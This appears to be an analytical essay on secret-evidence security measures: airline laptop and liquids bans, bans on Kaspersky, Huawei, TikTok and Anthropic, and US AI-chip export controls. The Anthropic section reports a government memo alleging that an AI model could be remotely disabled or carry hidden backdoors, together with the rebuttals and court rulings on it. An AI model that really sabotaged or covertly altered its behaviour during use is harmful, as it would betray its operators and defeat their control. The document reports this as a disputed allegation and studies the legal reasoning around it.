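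Many people suspected that the laptop ban had a commercial motive. American airlines had long complained that Emirates, Etihad and Qatar Airways received unfair subsidies, and the ban covered the home airports of all three. It also hurt their trade with their most valuable customers, business travellers, who like to work on board and, as Fortune (2017) noted, pay at least double the average fare. In April Emirates cut its flights to the United States, blaming the ban and Trump's orders restricting travel from several Muslim countries. The suspicion is reasonable but unproven, because a government that feared bombs at Gulf airports could have issued the same order as one that wanted to help its airlines.

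### Two governments, two lists

Britain announced its own ban a few hours after the American one. Both bans covered flights from Turkey, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Britain added Lebanon and Tunisia but left out the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait and Morocco. IATA, the airline trade association, calculated in *UK government announces restrictions on carriage of electronic items in the cabin* (2017) that the British ban affected about 393 flights a week, or 2.7 percent of scheduled international flights to Britain.

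Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 22nd March 2017* (2017) reproduces the next day's House of Commons debate. Richard Burden, an opposition spokesman, asked why the British and American governments had apparently drawn different conclusions from the same intelligence. Chris Grayling, the transport secretary, said the American list was a matter for the Americans. When Desmond Swayne, an MP from Grayling's party, asked why laptops would be safer in the hold, Grayling said he could not discuss the details. Gavin Shuker, another MP, pointed out that lithium batteries can be dangerous in the hold, where the crew may be unable to reach a fire.

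The differences between the American and British lists were the best evidence outsiders had. The British ban covered six British airlines, so it was unlikely to be meant to protect them, which makes it more believable that the intelligence was serious. But Britain still allowed laptops on flights from Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Doha, which cast doubt on the part of the American list that looked most commercial. Australia, which shares intelligence closely with both countries, chose extra screening instead of a ban. Officials who had probably seen much of the same evidence therefore disagreed about the remedy, and the public can easily miss such disagreement when a minister says only that there is good reason to act.

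### How screening replaced the ban

On June 28 the United States announced stricter screening for all flights to the country, covering about 180 airlines and 280 airports. John Kelly, the homeland security secretary, said that the government could not play "international whack-a-mole" with each new threat, according to Good Morning America. Airlines under the ban could have it lifted by adopting the new measures. Earlier in June, a European industry official said that American proposals included testing for traces of explosives, closer vetting of airport staff and more detection dogs, Fortune reported.

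Abu Dhabi qualified on July 2, and Dubai, Istanbul and Doha followed within four days. The last airport qualified on July 20, when the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. ends airline laptop ban* (2017) reported that every airline and airport had complied with the first phase of the new rules. Britain began lifting its own restrictions later that month. The same officials accepted a less disruptive measure four months after imposing the ban, which suggests that the ban was stricter than necessary. In the officials' defence, airports needed time to install equipment and train staff, and the ban offered some protection until then.

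In July 2017 Australian police arrested men in Sydney over a plan to bomb an Etihad flight to Abu Dhabi. Islamic State members had sent them a bomb, which they hid in luggage meant for the hold. The plot supports the American government's general claim that terrorists were putting explosives in everyday items to attack aircraft. It doesn't confirm the specific warning, because the flight left from a country on neither list and the bomb was not in a laptop. It also shows that terrorists were trying to get bombs into the hold, where the ban had required passengers to put their laptops.

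To travellers, the announcements of 2006 and 2017 looked much alike, because both times officials cited intelligence, withheld the details and demanded immediate obedience. The main difference was that in 2006 the police had also made arrests, so the government would probably have to show its evidence to defence lawyers eventually. This made the first warning more credible, but it could still have been wrong, as the intelligence behind the recent Forest Gate raid had been.

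### What aviation security measures are worth

In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (2013), Mark Stewart and John Mueller use break-even analysis to estimate how often hijackings like those of September 11 would have to succeed without a security measure for that measure to be worth its cost. A second barrier in front of the cockpit door is worth its cost if there would be one such attack every 200 years, and arming pilots is worth it if there would be one every 50 years. Federal air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some flights, are worth their $1.2 billion a year only if there would be more than two such attacks every year.

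In their 2018 paper, Stewart and Mueller estimated the benefits of security measures against bombs carried by passengers. They assumed a 15 percent chance each year of an attempt by terrorists whom security had not deterred, and a loss of $25 billion if it succeeded. In their model, air marshals reduce the risk by 0.07 percentage points, so the expected saving is 0.15 × 0.0007 × $25 billion, or about $2.6 million a year. The marshals' work against bombers costs $105.5 million, so it returns about two cents per dollar. Officers who watch passengers for suspicious behaviour return five cents, and security checkpoints 15 cents.

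The estimate for checkpoints is uncertain. Stewart and Mueller had little data on how often each measure would stop a bomber, so they had to use their judgment, and they chose 30 percent for checkpoints. A former chief risk officer of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport security, put the figure at 75 to 85 percent. At 80 percent, the same formula gives a return of roughly 35 cents per dollar. That is still a loss, but it is close to the 33 cents that Stewart and Mueller would tolerate because the estimates are so uncertain.

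Neither result covers the liquids rule, but the figures behind them allow a rough estimate. Those figures include about 10 billion passengers at American airports between 2001 and 2018, or nearly 600 million a year. If the rule costs each passenger 50 cents in lost time and discarded bottles, it costs about $300 million a year and pays for itself by preventing one $25 billion bombing about every 80 years. At $2 per passenger, it would have to prevent one about every 20 years. An irritating rule can therefore be reasonable, but only if it stops attacks that police and the other layers of security would miss.

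*Aviation Security* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that TSA had no data on how far any of its measures deterred attacks. TSA had no data on the effectiveness of air marshals, whose main purpose is deterrence, and it lacked valid evidence for most of the signs that its behaviour officers looked for. The auditors had access to secret test results, which they left out of the public version, so they were in effect cleared reviewers. TSA later studied how attackers might respond to changes in security, and the auditors accepted that it had carried out their recommendations.

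Researchers have also estimated how many people die because travellers drive instead of flying. In 2007 the economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon found that new baggage screening after the September 11 attacks had reduced American air travel by about 6 percent. They estimated that the resulting increase in driving probably caused more than 100 deaths. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on American roads in the year after the attacks because travellers were afraid to fly, a fear that good security might reduce. Short flights are the easiest to replace with a car journey, so this risk is more relevant to a domestic liquids rule than to a laptop ban on flights from Dubai.

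### Why the absence of an attack proves little

If no attack occurs in the year after a ban, the ban may have worked or the threat may never have existed. Suppose there is an even chance that a plot exists, and that a real plot would have a 30 percent chance of succeeding within a year without a ban and a 3 percent chance with one. Without a ban, a year with no attack should lower the probability that the plot exists from 50 to about 41 percent. With a ban, it should lower it only to about 49 percent. The better a control works, the less people learn from the absence of an attack. Officials can't claim much credit for a year without an attack either, because there would be an 85 percent chance of one even if the ban were useless.

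Other evidence can separate the two explanations. Screeners may catch somebody with a bomb, or police may find one in a search and prosecutors may prove in court what it was for, as they did with the liquids plot. Comparing places without a ban can also help. Passengers kept their laptops on flights from Dubai to London throughout spring 2017, and nobody bombed one. This is only weak evidence against the wider American list, because four months is a short time and terrorists might have preferred an American target.

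### Twenty years of a temporary rule

According to Calder's *Airport security rules*, governments introduced the liquids rule in 2006 as "a temporary measure", and most airports still enforce it. The main change is newer scanners, which make three-dimensional images of a bag so that staff can check larger bottles instead of banning them. In 2019 the British government promised to relax the rule at major airports by 2022, then moved the deadline to June 2024. A week after that deadline passed, it ordered airports that already had the new scanners to bring back the 100 ml limit and apply individually for permission to lift it.

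Heathrow finished installing its scanners in January 2026, at a cost of £1 billion, and now allows containers of up to two litres. London City had lifted its limit in 2023, while Stansted, Luton and Manchester still had theirs when Heathrow changed, according to AFAR's *Getting Through Security at London's Heathrow Airport Just Got Much Easier*. By August 2026, airports including Rome Fiumicino, Vienna, Dublin and Kraków also allowed two litres, though 100 ml remained the general European rule, according to Yıldırım Gazetesi's *Valiz hazırlarken dikkat! Uçak yolculuğunda 100 ml kuralı değişiyor*. Shannon followed in September, according to Falconer's *Shannon Airport raises hand luggage liquid limit to 2 litres* (2026). In the United States, a TSA official said in September 2025 that the agency was "aggressively weighing" a change. The new scanners let many American passengers leave liquids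 in their bags, but International Business Times' *TSA's CT Scanners Now Installed at Hundreds of US Airports in 2026* (2026) reported that the 3.4-ounce limit still applied at most airports.

The danger may remain even after the rule's many years in force, since somebody could try the 2006 method again. But the rule had no expiry date to force a review, and officials had little reason to start one. They would take the blame if they lifted the limit shortly before a bombing, whereas keeping it needlessly would only annoy passengers, each of whom loses too little to organise against it.

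The laptop ban had no expiry date either. The Department of Homeland Security's *Q&A* described it as lasting "indefinitely". On why the ban wouldn't become permanent like the liquids rule, it referred readers to an earlier statement that the ban would last until the threat changed. The ban ended quickly because a few airlines were losing valuable customers and the government gave them a list of things they could do to end it. Officials could have done something similar for airports in 2006 by saying what a scanner would have to detect before the liquids limit could be lifted.

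## Bans on technology suppliers and what courts require: Kaspersky, Huawei, TikTok and Anthropic

Airlines could end the laptop ban by improving their screening, but a technology supplier cannot end a ban imposed because a foreign state could order it to spy, since it cannot change that state's laws. The US government raised this concern about Kaspersky and TikTok, and the British government raised a similar one about Huawei. In 2026 the US Defense Department applied a label meant for saboteurs to an American company, Anthropic, although no foreign state was involved.

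### Kaspersky

Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer, sends suspicious files to its maker and installs updates automatically. Anyone who controlled the maker could search its customers' files or damage their systems. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian federal agencies 90 days to start removing the products of Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow company. The department cited the software's access, some Kaspersky officials' ties to Russian intelligence, and Russian law. A legal report that the department commissioned, quoted by the Internet Governance Project (2018), concluded that Kaspersky had to store data about communications in Russia and provide it to state bodies, including the FSB security service, and that from July 2018 it would have to do the same with the content of those communications.

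That November a senior department official told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that Kaspersky had helped anyone breach federal systems. A month earlier, the New York Times had reported that Israeli spies inside Kaspersky's network had watched Russian government hackers use its software to look for American secrets. Kaspersky denied helping the hackers. The report and the denial could both be true, because hackers can misuse a company's software without its help, but outsiders couldn't check either.

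Kaspersky offered to let the US government inspect its source code and later opened centres where officials could read it. Inspectors might find a hidden function in the version they were shown, but the next update could add one, and the code would not show what happened to customers' files after they reached Moscow. Kaspersky later moved some data processing to Switzerland and proposed independent checks of its updates. The Commerce Department was not persuaded, and in 2024 it banned sales of the software nationwide.

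No court tested the evidence for the 2017 directive. Congress passed its own ban, which became law in December 2017. The law firm Venable (2018) explains that the ban covered every Kaspersky product and dropped the directive's exceptions for military and intelligence systems. A judge then dismissed Kaspersky's suit against the directive because the new law would still have banned the products if Kaspersky had won.

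Kaspersky also challenged the law as a bill of attainder, an act of Congress that punishes a named person without trial. In its complaint, Kaspersky Lab (2018) argued that Congress had ignored less burdensome alternatives and that this suggested an intent to punish. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed. Tatel (2018), writing for the three judges, called the ban a reasonable response to the "not insignificant probability" that the products could have compromised federal systems and to the size of the possible harm, as Courthouse News reported. The action threshold rests on the same reasoning, but with numbers. The judges didn't have to find that Kaspersky had done anything wrong, only that Congress was trying to prevent harm.

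### Huawei

Britain made the most serious attempt to check a suspected supplier's products. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened a centre in Banbury where British staff with security clearances examined the company's code. Huawei paid for the centre, and from 2014 a board led by a British intelligence official supervised it.

The board's 2019 report described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, so it was hard to be sure that a known flaw had been fixed everywhere. The code also contained hundreds of uses of unsafe methods for copying data, although safer ones were available. The board could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risk in the long term. But the National Cyber Security Centre, the public-facing part of the signals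 intelligence agency GCHQ, did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

Bad code is a security problem whoever wrote it, because Russian or criminal hackers can exploit it as easily as Chinese ones. It also makes sabotage harder to detect, since a deliberate flaw would look like the accidental ones. The inspectors also could not reliably confirm that the code they read was the code running in British networks. For both reasons, they could not determine whether Huawei had committed sabotage.

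In January 2020 the British government classed Huawei as a "high-risk vendor", barred it from the most sensitive parts of the 5G mobile network and limited it to 35 percent of the rest. Two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported American officials' claim that Huawei could secretly enter networks through access points meant for police wiretaps. The officials had reportedly given Britain and Germany the details in late 2019. Huawei denied the claim. If the report was right, British officials had probably seen the secret evidence when they chose to limit Huawei rather than ban it.

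The British government changed its policy on Huawei in July 2020 without announcing any discovery of sabotage. In May, the United States had tightened its export controls to stop Huawei from obtaining chips made with American technology. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips, and that Britain could no longer manage the risk. The government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after 2020 and to remove it all by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, expected the ban and the earlier limits to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

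The official reason therefore resulted partly from another government's pre-emptive control. The US government and many Conservative MPs had also been pressing for a ban, and it's hard to say how much the technical advice mattered by itself. But outsiders could check most of the official reason, because the American rule and the inspectors' reports were public.

### TikTok

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would bar app stores and hosting companies from serving the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the app's American business by January 19, 2025. Officials feared that China could obtain data about TikTok's 170 million American users or secretly influence what they watched.

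The government told the D.C. Circuit that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. It also gave the judges secret evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not read. The judges upheld the law in December 2024 on the public evidence alone, and the Supreme Court unanimously did the same on January 17, 2025.

The Supreme Court assumed that the law burdened free speech and asked whether it served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. It held that the danger to users' data was enough to justify the law. Nobody disputed how much data TikTok collected, and Chinese law can require companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence services. The Court gave the government's judgement "substantial respect" and said that lawmakers may have to act on inferences before the evidence is complete. Justice Neil Gorsuch,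 who agreed with the result, was pleased that the Court had not considered the secret filings, because he saw obvious constitutional concerns in using evidence that one side cannot see.

The ban then took TikTok offline in the United States for only about 14 hours. On January 20 President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he kept extending the delay. In January 2026 ByteDance gave control of TikTok's American business to a joint venture whose main investors include the software company Oracle. ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 percent.

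So the government left the danger in place for a year after persuading the Supreme Court that it was serious. A new president had taken office and was entitled to weigh the danger differently, and the threat of a ban helped bring about the sale. But the delay is hard to reconcile with a deadline so tight that the Court had to rule a week after hearing the case.

### Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In 2025 it asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it did not agree. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic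 as essential to national security and forced it to supply the models.

Three days later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic estimated that these measures would have cost it billions of dollars in 2026. It sued in two courts because the department had issued the label under two laws.

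The California case produced an unusually complete public record. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo. Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the memo and dated it March 2, after Hegseth's announcement. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden backdoors.

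Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector replied in written declarations that the company cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test it first. On March 17 Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would interfere with Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, did not include this claim. The department's lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. They also said that access to installed models was not the department's true concern, which left only its distrust of Anthropic.

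The claim failed because people who understood the technology could read it. If the government had classified the memo and shown it only to the judge, she would have had nobody to tell her that its four pages about backdoors were wrong.

On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. She doubted that officials believed their own warning. The day after the department issued the label, Michael had emailed Anthropic to say they were "very close" to a deal, and agencies later discussed how to use the company's Mythos model. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of its product.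 That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another vendor, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but it doesn't explain a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, under a different law. That law covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, while the law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority decided Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that manipulation requires no bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does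 it". The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the law in the California case.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading seems better suited to a law about sabotage. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could make any developer a supply chain risk.

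On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former security officials supported the request and complained that the decision came first and the reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant one. In late November, the Defense Department could still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the wider bans were not in force. The June 2026 export order that took two Anthropic models offline was a separate measure.

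### What a supplier is entitled to see

The leading case on secret evidence against a company involved Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners. In 2012 Ralls bought several wind farm projects in Oregon near restricted airspace that the US Navy used. President Obama ordered it to sell them on the advice of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks. The government did not show Ralls the evidence behind the order.

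Judge Henderson, who dissented in the Anthropic case twelve years later, wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014). The court held that the government had taken Ralls's property without the due process the Constitution guarantees, and that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted that the government could still withhold classified information. Ralls and the government settled in 2015, so it is unknown whether a response would have changed the government's decision.

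In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied the same rule to the Defense Department's list of "Chinese military companies", which cannot receive certain federal contracts and loans. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the court ruled for a maker of laser sensors for cars, holding that the department should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence before listing it. Officials may delay only if they can explain why a warning would do harm in that case. The department argued that companies might hide their ties to China if warned, but Hesai already knew it was under suspicion because the department had listed it before. The court also did not require Hesai to prove that its reply would have changed the decision.

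Four days earlier, the court had ruled on a case in which the department's explanation was secret. The department had decided that DJI, the drone maker, contributed to China's defence industry, and had blacked out all of its explanation except the heading. A lower court upheld the finding without reading the secret text, relying instead on arguments from the government's lawyers. Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, explained that a court must judge an agency by the agency's own reasons, which in this case might have had nothing to do with the lawyers' arguments. The court sent the case back to the lower court, which may read the secret text and decide whether DJI's lawyers can see any of it.

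American judges can read secret evidence *ex parte* (without the other side present), and the law behind the list expressly allows it. Britain and some other countries appoint security-cleared "special advocates" to challenge such evidence for the absent party.

A company that gets a hearing may still lose, because the standard of proof is low. DJI failed to overturn another finding, that it knowingly received Chinese state assistance. The government relied mainly on a news article about benefits for companies with DJI's official status, and the court thought it reasonable to infer that DJI was actually receiving them. But judges do find errors when they can examine the reasons. On August 7, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), a Washington judge temporarily blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company, because all three of the department's reasons were factually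 deficient.

These cases require the government to reveal what it safely can, ideally before it acts, and to defend the reasons it actually had. None of them requires the government to say how likely the threat is.

### When judges should defer on facts

Judicial deference means a court accepts the government's judgement instead of forming its own. Deference on the meaning of a law differs from deference on facts, such as whether a company can switch off a model.

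Three main arguments support judges deferring to officials on facts. Officials see reports from many sources and have experience interpreting them, while a judge sees one file. Officials can also act within hours. Finally, voters can remove a president who misjudges a threat, but not a federal judge. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April 2026 to suspend the label on Anthropic, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

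Secrecy weakens the argument from accountability, because voters can't punish a misjudgement they never hear about. The argument from expertise holds only if officials used their expertise. Robert Chesney, a law professor, examined these arguments in *National Security Fact Deference* (2009) and argued that judges should ask whether the government's supposed advantages matter for the particular fact in dispute and whether officials really drew on them, rather than defer merely because a case concerns national security.

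His test separates the cases well. Intelligence agencies probably know more than any judge about whether Russia would exploit an antivirus company. They have no such advantage in judging whether Anthropic can reach an installed model, an engineering question that the company's staff could answer. The department also did not use its intelligence expertise. Its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, whose job was research and engineering.

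*Korematsu v. United States* (1944) is the standard warning against deference. In 1942 the US Army forced more than 110,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, to leave the West Coast. Fred Korematsu refused to go and was convicted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction six to three because it would not reject the military's judgement that some of these people were dangerous and could not be identified in time.

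Both claims were unsound, and the government had evidence against them. General John DeWitt, who gave the order, had reported illegal radio transmissions and signals to enemy ships. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had investigated such reports and found nothing to support them. A naval intelligence officer had advised that the authorities could deal with the few dangerous people individually. The first version of DeWitt's report said that lack of time was not the problem, because he believed no inquiry could tell loyal people from disloyal ones. War Department officials had him change this passage and burned copies of the original. Two Justice Department lawyers tried to warn the Supreme Court in a footnote, but their superiors weakened it.

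Researchers found these documents about forty years later. In 1983 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, who later ruled against the encryption controls in the Bernstein case, set aside Korematsu's conviction. A reviewer with a security clearance could have discovered the problem in 1944 by reading the FBI's files. Reading the files would not have exposed the error about Iraq's mobile laboratories, because the files themselves were wrong.

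*Korematsu* shows why courts should be more willing to check a claim about a past event, such as a radio signal, than a prediction about a foreign government. It doesn't show that courts should never defer, because a supplier that loses a contract suffers far less than a family that loses its home. In 2018 the Supreme Court called *Korematsu* "gravely wrong the day it was decided", but the same decision deferred to President Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. A year later the Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. Just Security quotes its remark in that case that judges need not "exhibit a naivete from which ordinary citizens are free". The two decisions support different outcomes when officials give a doubtful reason and also invoke national security, as they did with Anthropic.

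### Can public facts about a supplier justify a ban?

The government won the Kaspersky and TikTok cases mostly with facts that anyone could check, such as who owned the company, what access its product had, and which laws it had to follow. If such facts are enough to justify a ban, the government can keep its sources secret without asking anyone to trust claims they can't check.

Critics reply that these facts prove vulnerability but not intent, since a law that lets Russia give Kaspersky orders doesn't show that Russia has given any or will. The law also applies to every other company in the same position, so it cannot explain why officials chose Kaspersky. US agencies have similar powers under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them compel American companies to help collect foreigners' communications. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down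 an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, largely because of such powers.

The reply is correct, but a government may not need to prove intent. The probability of an attack through a supplier is roughly the chance that the state would give the order multiplied by the chance that the supplier would obey. The compulsion law makes the second chance high but is little evidence about the first. The more burdensome the ban, the higher the first chance must be to justify it.

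Suppose that replacing Kaspersky's software cost federal agencies $20 million and would prevent 90 percent of the damage from a $5 billion breach. The action threshold would be a breach probability of about 0.4 percent, and Russia's record of hacking American government networks would convince most people that the risk was higher. Now suppose that removing Huawei's equipment for £2 billion would prevent half the damage from a £40 billion attack on British networks. The threshold would be 10 percent. The text of a Chinese law can't show that the risk is that high, so the government would need evidence about China's plans, a larger estimate of the damage or a cheaper measure.

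Britain's first decision on Huawei was a cheaper measure of this kind, a limit on any high-risk vendor's share of the network. Such a limit reduces the damage from sabotage, bad code or a supplier's bankruptcy without anyone having to prove what Beijing intends. The Defense Department could similarly have reduced its dependence on Anthropic by buying models from several companies. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that there were many other vendors to choose from.

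## US export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, the US government has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China because it worries about what a rival state might do with products that American companies sell. The restrictions on Kaspersky and Huawei instead addressed what a rival state might do with products that its own companies sold abroad. Outsiders have had unusually good evidence for checking the US government's reasons for the chip controls, because China's armed forces advertise for suppliers, smugglers are tried in court, and Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips, must report its sales to China to shareholders.

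### The October 2022 rule

Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips, often tens of thousands at a time. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department issued a rule that required exporters to get a licence before sending the most powerful of these chips to China. The department would normally refuse, and the licence requirement took effect two weeks later. The rule also restricted parts for Chinese supercomputers, machines for making advanced chips, and American help to Chinese chip factories. Nvidia and its competitor AMD had already received "is informed" letters in late August, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2022). These private notices impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately.

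The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, gave the official explanation in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military planning, and run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It also mentioned the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

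Some of the basis for this was public. The bureau quoted the threat assessment that the intelligence agencies published in April 2021, in which they expected China to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. It also listed earlier decisions to blacklist Chinese organisations, including four connected to supercomputers that officials believed were used in nuclear weapons work. But the assessment was about how many warheads China would have, and in its explanation the bureau named no weapon that an American AI chip had helped to design.

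The bureau relied more on an argument that anyone could follow. The same chips can simulate a nuclear explosion or train a chatbot, and Chinese policy is to share civilian technology with the military, so an exporter can't tell where a chip will end up. Like the argument about Russian law in the Kaspersky case, this argument shows that misuse is possible but not how much damage it would do. The bureau did not invite comments before it issued the rule, citing urgency.

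### How Nvidia designed chips to fit the rules

The bureau scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 989 × 16, or 15,824. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia therefore sold China a version with a slower connection and the same computing power.

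| Chip | Computing score | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | Licences considered case by case since January 2026 |

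In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test and added one for performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its size. The bureau also extended licensing to 43 countries because Chinese buyers were using intermediaries abroad, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia responded with the H20. It has much less computing power than the H100 but faster memory, so it is poor for training models and good for running them.

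The months of legal H800 sales in 2023 proved important. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones. A year later John Moolenaar (2026), chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described records that his committee had obtained from Nvidia. According to the records, the full training of DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.788 million hours of H800 time. At $2 an hour, that comes to $5.58 million, the amount DeepSeek said it had spent on computing. The records also showed that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek use the chips efficiently.

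The bureau's mistake was technical and had nothing to do with intelligence. Chip engineers might have caught it if they had seen a draft, although advance notice would also have given Chinese companies time to stockpile.

### Four reversals and the reasons for them

The Biden administration's last major chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, extended licensing requirements worldwide. It sorted countries into three tiers, with few limits for 18 close allies and caps for most others. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. One reason for the worldwide scope was that Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was a top customer of American cloud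 companies, and that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese firms.

In May 2025, just before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the bureau did not say what would replace the rule. It objected publicly that the rule would burden American companies and offend the countries in the second tier. Someone could object to these effects and still believe in the threat.

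The H20 reversal is harder to explain this way. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H20s to China, because they might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. By mid-July it had promised to grant the licences. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025). China had restricted exports of rare earths, the metals that go into strong magnets, and Washington wanted the shipments to resume. Lutnick also gave a strategic reason, calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" product and saying he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (NTD, *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks*). In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

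In December 2025 President Trump approved sales to China of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's computing score. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Exporters had to have the chips tested in the United States and could ship China no more than half as many as they sold to American customers, according to the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The government also collected a 25 percent tariff. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later cited three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

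In November 2026 the government tightened the rules again. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to chips with a combined score of more than 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and addressed the rental problem, which analysts had described publicly almost two years earlier.

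Officials disagreed about this rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau said the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for a law to cover it, but the law did not pass. The bureau now maintains that a 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), this surprised companies that thought they had been obeying the law.

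### What a traded control does to a warning

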